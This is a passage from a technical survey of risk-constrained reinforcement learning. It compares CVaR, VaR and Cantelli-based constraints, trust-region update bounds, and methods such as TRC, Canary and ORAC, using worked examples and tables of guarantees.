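Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues proved only a local result for their method, which is based on the total cost of an episode. This approach is not inherently limited to local results, although Lee and colleagues say it cannot show any meaningful relation between the original problem and its Lagrangian.

Fix the threshold and rewrite the constraint as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-s)_+\big]\le(1-\alpha)(d-s).$$

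Once the state includes the accumulated cost, the overrun is an ordinary cost at the end of the episode. Its expectation is linear in the augmented occupancy measure, so the problem is again a standard CMDP and has zero duality gap under Slater's condition. Choosing the best threshold afterwards gives the same partial duality that Lee and colleagues prove for pooled costs.

For a small known model, this gives a way to find the best policy to any desired accuracy. If total costs lie between 0 and 100, one can solve a linear program for each of about 1,000 thresholds spaced 0.1 apart and keep the best result. That result is feasible, and because raising the threshold by 0.1 raises $H$ by at most 0.1, it earns at least as much as the best policy for a limit 0.1 stricter.

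The main advantage of pooled costs is computational, because they do not require an augmented state. However, they cannot distinguish policy A from policy B.

### Limits on CVaR at every update

Because the threshold is fixed, CPO's worst-case bound can also be extended to CVaR. The following bound is derived from two known results rather than quoted from a published theorem.

Suppose costs are non-negative and $s\ge0$. The redistributed cost of Muni and colleagues charges each step for the overrun it adds, and its discounted total is exactly $(C-s)_+$. It is therefore an ordinary discounted cost on the augmented state, and Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues applies to it. If the update keeps the surrogate for $H$ within $d$, then

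$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi_{k+1})\le H(\pi_{k+1},s)\le d+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_s}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is again the size of the trust region and $\epsilon_s$ is the largest average advantage for the overrun cost in any augmented state. The first inequality holds for every threshold, so a poor choice makes the update more cautious but does not invalidate the bound.

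The algorithm can reset $s$ to the current policy's VaR before each update, which makes $H$ as small as possible. The policy should then depend on the accumulated cost and the step number rather than on the remaining threshold, so that changing $s$ does not change the policy. If the algorithm also uses CPO's theoretical penalties in place of the trust region, and all values are exact, then updating a policy within its CVaR limit always produces another policy within the limit.

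The bound is even weaker than the one for expected costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_s=1$, CPO's permitted excess is 1,400 for an expected cost and 28,000 at level 0.95. Limiting the excess to 1 at that level would require $\delta$ to be about $1.3\times10^{-11}$, 400 times smaller than for an expected cost.

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) gives a bound of this kind, assuming that the total cost follows a Gaussian distribution. CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.06 at level 0.95. Kim and Oh bound how much an update can change the mean and the mean square of the cost, then combine the two bounds. The penalty is divided by the new policy's standard deviation, so it becomes very large when the cost is almost constant. Like CPO, the practical algorithm drops the penalty and uses a trust region.

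Under the Gaussian assumption, the formula can miss most of the risk. For policy B, it gives 21.5 at level 0.95, close to the true CVaR of 20, but 27.5 at level 0.99, where the true CVaR is 100. Kim and Oh report that TRC satisfied its constraints in all their experiments, including those on simulated robots and a real wheeled robot, and achieved 1.93 times the performance of other methods. Their *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* extends TRC to data from earlier policies.

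### A global optimum for spectral risk measures

Spectral measures include weighted averages of CVaR at several levels, and each level has its own threshold. Once all the thresholds are fixed, the measure becomes the expectation of a convex function of the total cost. Kim et al. (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, use an algorithm that similarly splits the problem in two. An outer problem optimizes variables from the dual form of the risk measure, and an inner problem finds the best policy for given values of those variables.

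One paper claims to be the first to guarantee convergence to an optimum in the tabular setting, where the policy has separate action probabilities for every state. This guarantee is much stronger than local convergence, and it is compatible with the duality gap because the inner problem does not include the outer variables. The paper also reports that its algorithm performed best on continuous control tasks among the risk-constrained algorithms that met their limits. The theorem does not cover those tasks because they have too many states for a table.

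The outer problem gets harder as the risk measure becomes more detailed. A simple search over 5,000 thresholds for one CVaR level would become a search over 25 million pairs of thresholds for two levels.

### Bounding the tail with the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, bound VaR without assuming any particular distribution. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount when only its variance is known. For a cost with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a sufficient condition for the VaR limit is

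$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\le d.$$

The left side is also at least as high as the CVaR, so the same condition guarantees a CVaR limit. For policy B at level 0.95, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95, which gives a Cantelli figure of about 44. B would therefore fail the condition with a limit of 40, although its CVaR is 20 and its VaR is 0. At level 0.99, B's Cantelli figure is 100, which equals its CVaR. Policy A has no variance, so its Cantelli figure is its mean, 1.

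To control the variance during an update, the algorithm needs the mean square of the total cost. If $y_t$ is the discounted cost accumulated before step $t$, then

$$C^2=\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\gamma^t c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

With $y_t$ and the current discount $\gamma^t$ in the state, this is an ordinary discounted sum, and CPO's argument applies. Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound for

$$B(\pi)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2,$$

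which must be at most zero. Their bound is also loose. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the limit is 25, the current mean is 20, and both maximum advantages in the theorem are 1. With the usual $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound permits $B$ to reach 6.8 million, although it can never exceed 47,500. Their experiments used undiscounted costs, for which the bound is infinite.

The experiments compared Canary with other methods on three simulated tasks, with a 2% limit on the probability of exceeding the cost budget. EcoAnt has a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal has a robot that must avoid hazards, and IcyLake has a small grid with costly tiles. The table shows the share of 30 training runs whose violation probability averaged at most 2% over the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

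| Task | Canary | Trust-region method with a CVaR limit | CPO with a cost of 1 for exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 100%, 81 | 0%, 123 | 0%, 203 |
| PointGoal | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 6.4 | 0%, 12.1 |
| IcyLake | 87%, 0.67 | 53%, 0.93 | 7%, 0.96 |

Canary was at least as reliable as the other two methods on every task but always earned the least reward. Any policy that met the CVaR limit would also have met the 2% limit, so the CVaR method's failures on EcoAnt came from estimation or optimization, not from the choice of constraint.

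Canary's success does not follow directly from its theory either. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with policies that violated the Cantelli condition. The policies still stayed within 2% in most runs because the condition is much stricter than necessary. Tangri and Calliess also found that a Gaussian model would have underestimated the violation probability on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

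### How little data the tail contains

All these methods have to estimate the tail from samples. At level 0.99, only 10 episodes in a batch of 1,000 fall in the worst 1%. An estimate of their average cost is roughly as noisy as an ordinary mean estimated from 10 episodes, and it would take a batch of 100,000 to match an ordinary mean estimated from 1,000.

Policy B's CVaR at this level is 100, and the usual estimate is the average cost of the 10 highest-cost episodes. About 13% of batches contain six or fewer costly episodes, which makes the estimate 60 or less. The estimate averages about 88 over many batches, because having too few costly episodes lowers it but having extra ones cannot raise it above 100. A batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no costly episodes, and the policy update then contains no information about the risk.

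Tangri and Calliess compare how the noise in an estimate grows, relative to the estimated quantity, as limits become stricter. With $N$ episodes, the relative variance is proportional to $1/(pN)$ for the violation probability $p$, $1/((1-\alpha)N)$ for CVaR, and $1/(fN)$ for the Cantelli condition, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost. Canary therefore has an advantage when most episodes have some cost, as with battery use. But for policy B, $f$ is 1%, so the mean and variance depend on the same few episodes as the tail.

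Certifying a finished policy is simpler than training one. If the total cost lies between 0 and 100 and the threshold is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on $H$, and therefore on CVaR. After 10,000 episodes, the 95% margin is about 1.2 for an expected cost but 24 for CVaR at level 0.95. Reducing the CVaR margin to 1.2 would take 4 million episodes.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, to model the tail of the cost distribution. The fitted tail can cover costs larger than any observed, but it can fail to account for a type of accident that has not yet occurred.

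### Exploring under a risk limit

Risk limits can also stop an agent from learning that a safe route exists. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied a maze with two paths to a goal. A guard occasionally appears on the short path and causes a very high cost, while the long path has a fixed cost within the limit. An existing risk-averse algorithm took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, which led the agent to overestimate the long path's cost.

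McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, uses a separate policy to collect data. It trains several networks to predict rewards and the distribution of costs, and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. The exploring policy favours actions with a high optimistic estimate of reward and a low optimistic estimate of the cost's CVaR. The weight on cost rises when this CVaR estimate is above the limit and falls when it is below. ORAC found the long path in the maze, and the researchers also report better trade-offs between reward and cost in robot navigation and building energy management.

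This approach is optimistic about cost. OptPess-LP and DOPE rely on pessimism about cost to prevent violations during learning, so their safety proofs do not apply here. Disagreement among networks may also fail to reveal rare costs. An action that incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of cases has a 61% chance of incurring no cost in its first 50 tries, and networks trained on those tries could all predict that it is safe.

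*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) proves a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of steps, but it applies CVaR to uncertainty about the model and has no cost constraint.

### Which guarantees exist for which limits

The table compares the main guarantees across four kinds of limit. "Restricted" means proved under the stated restriction, and "not checked" means a proof may or may not exist.

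| Guarantee | Expected cost | Failure probability | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at each update | Proved for exact values, up to a stated excess | Restricted: shields with a known or sampled model | Restricted: through the Cantelli condition, up to an excess | Restricted: Gaussian total cost. Direct theorem without that assumption: not found after a search |
| Zero duality gap | Proved under Slater's condition | Restricted: the state must record a failure | Restricted: limit written as a probability, accumulated cost in the state | Restricted: threshold fixed before the price. False if the threshold is free |
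| Convergence to a local optimum | Restricted: the price must settle below its cap | Restricted: the same, with episodes of bounded length | Restricted: as for failure probability | Restricted: as for failure probability |
| Convergence to a global optimum | Restricted: mainly tabular policies | Not checked | Not checked | Restricted: tabular policies |
| Convergence rate | Restricted: mainly tabular policies | Not checked | Not checked | Restricted: pooled costs, and only to a stationary point |
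| No violation while learning from finite data | Restricted: a known safe policy | Restricted: only after sampling for the shield | Not checked | Not checked |
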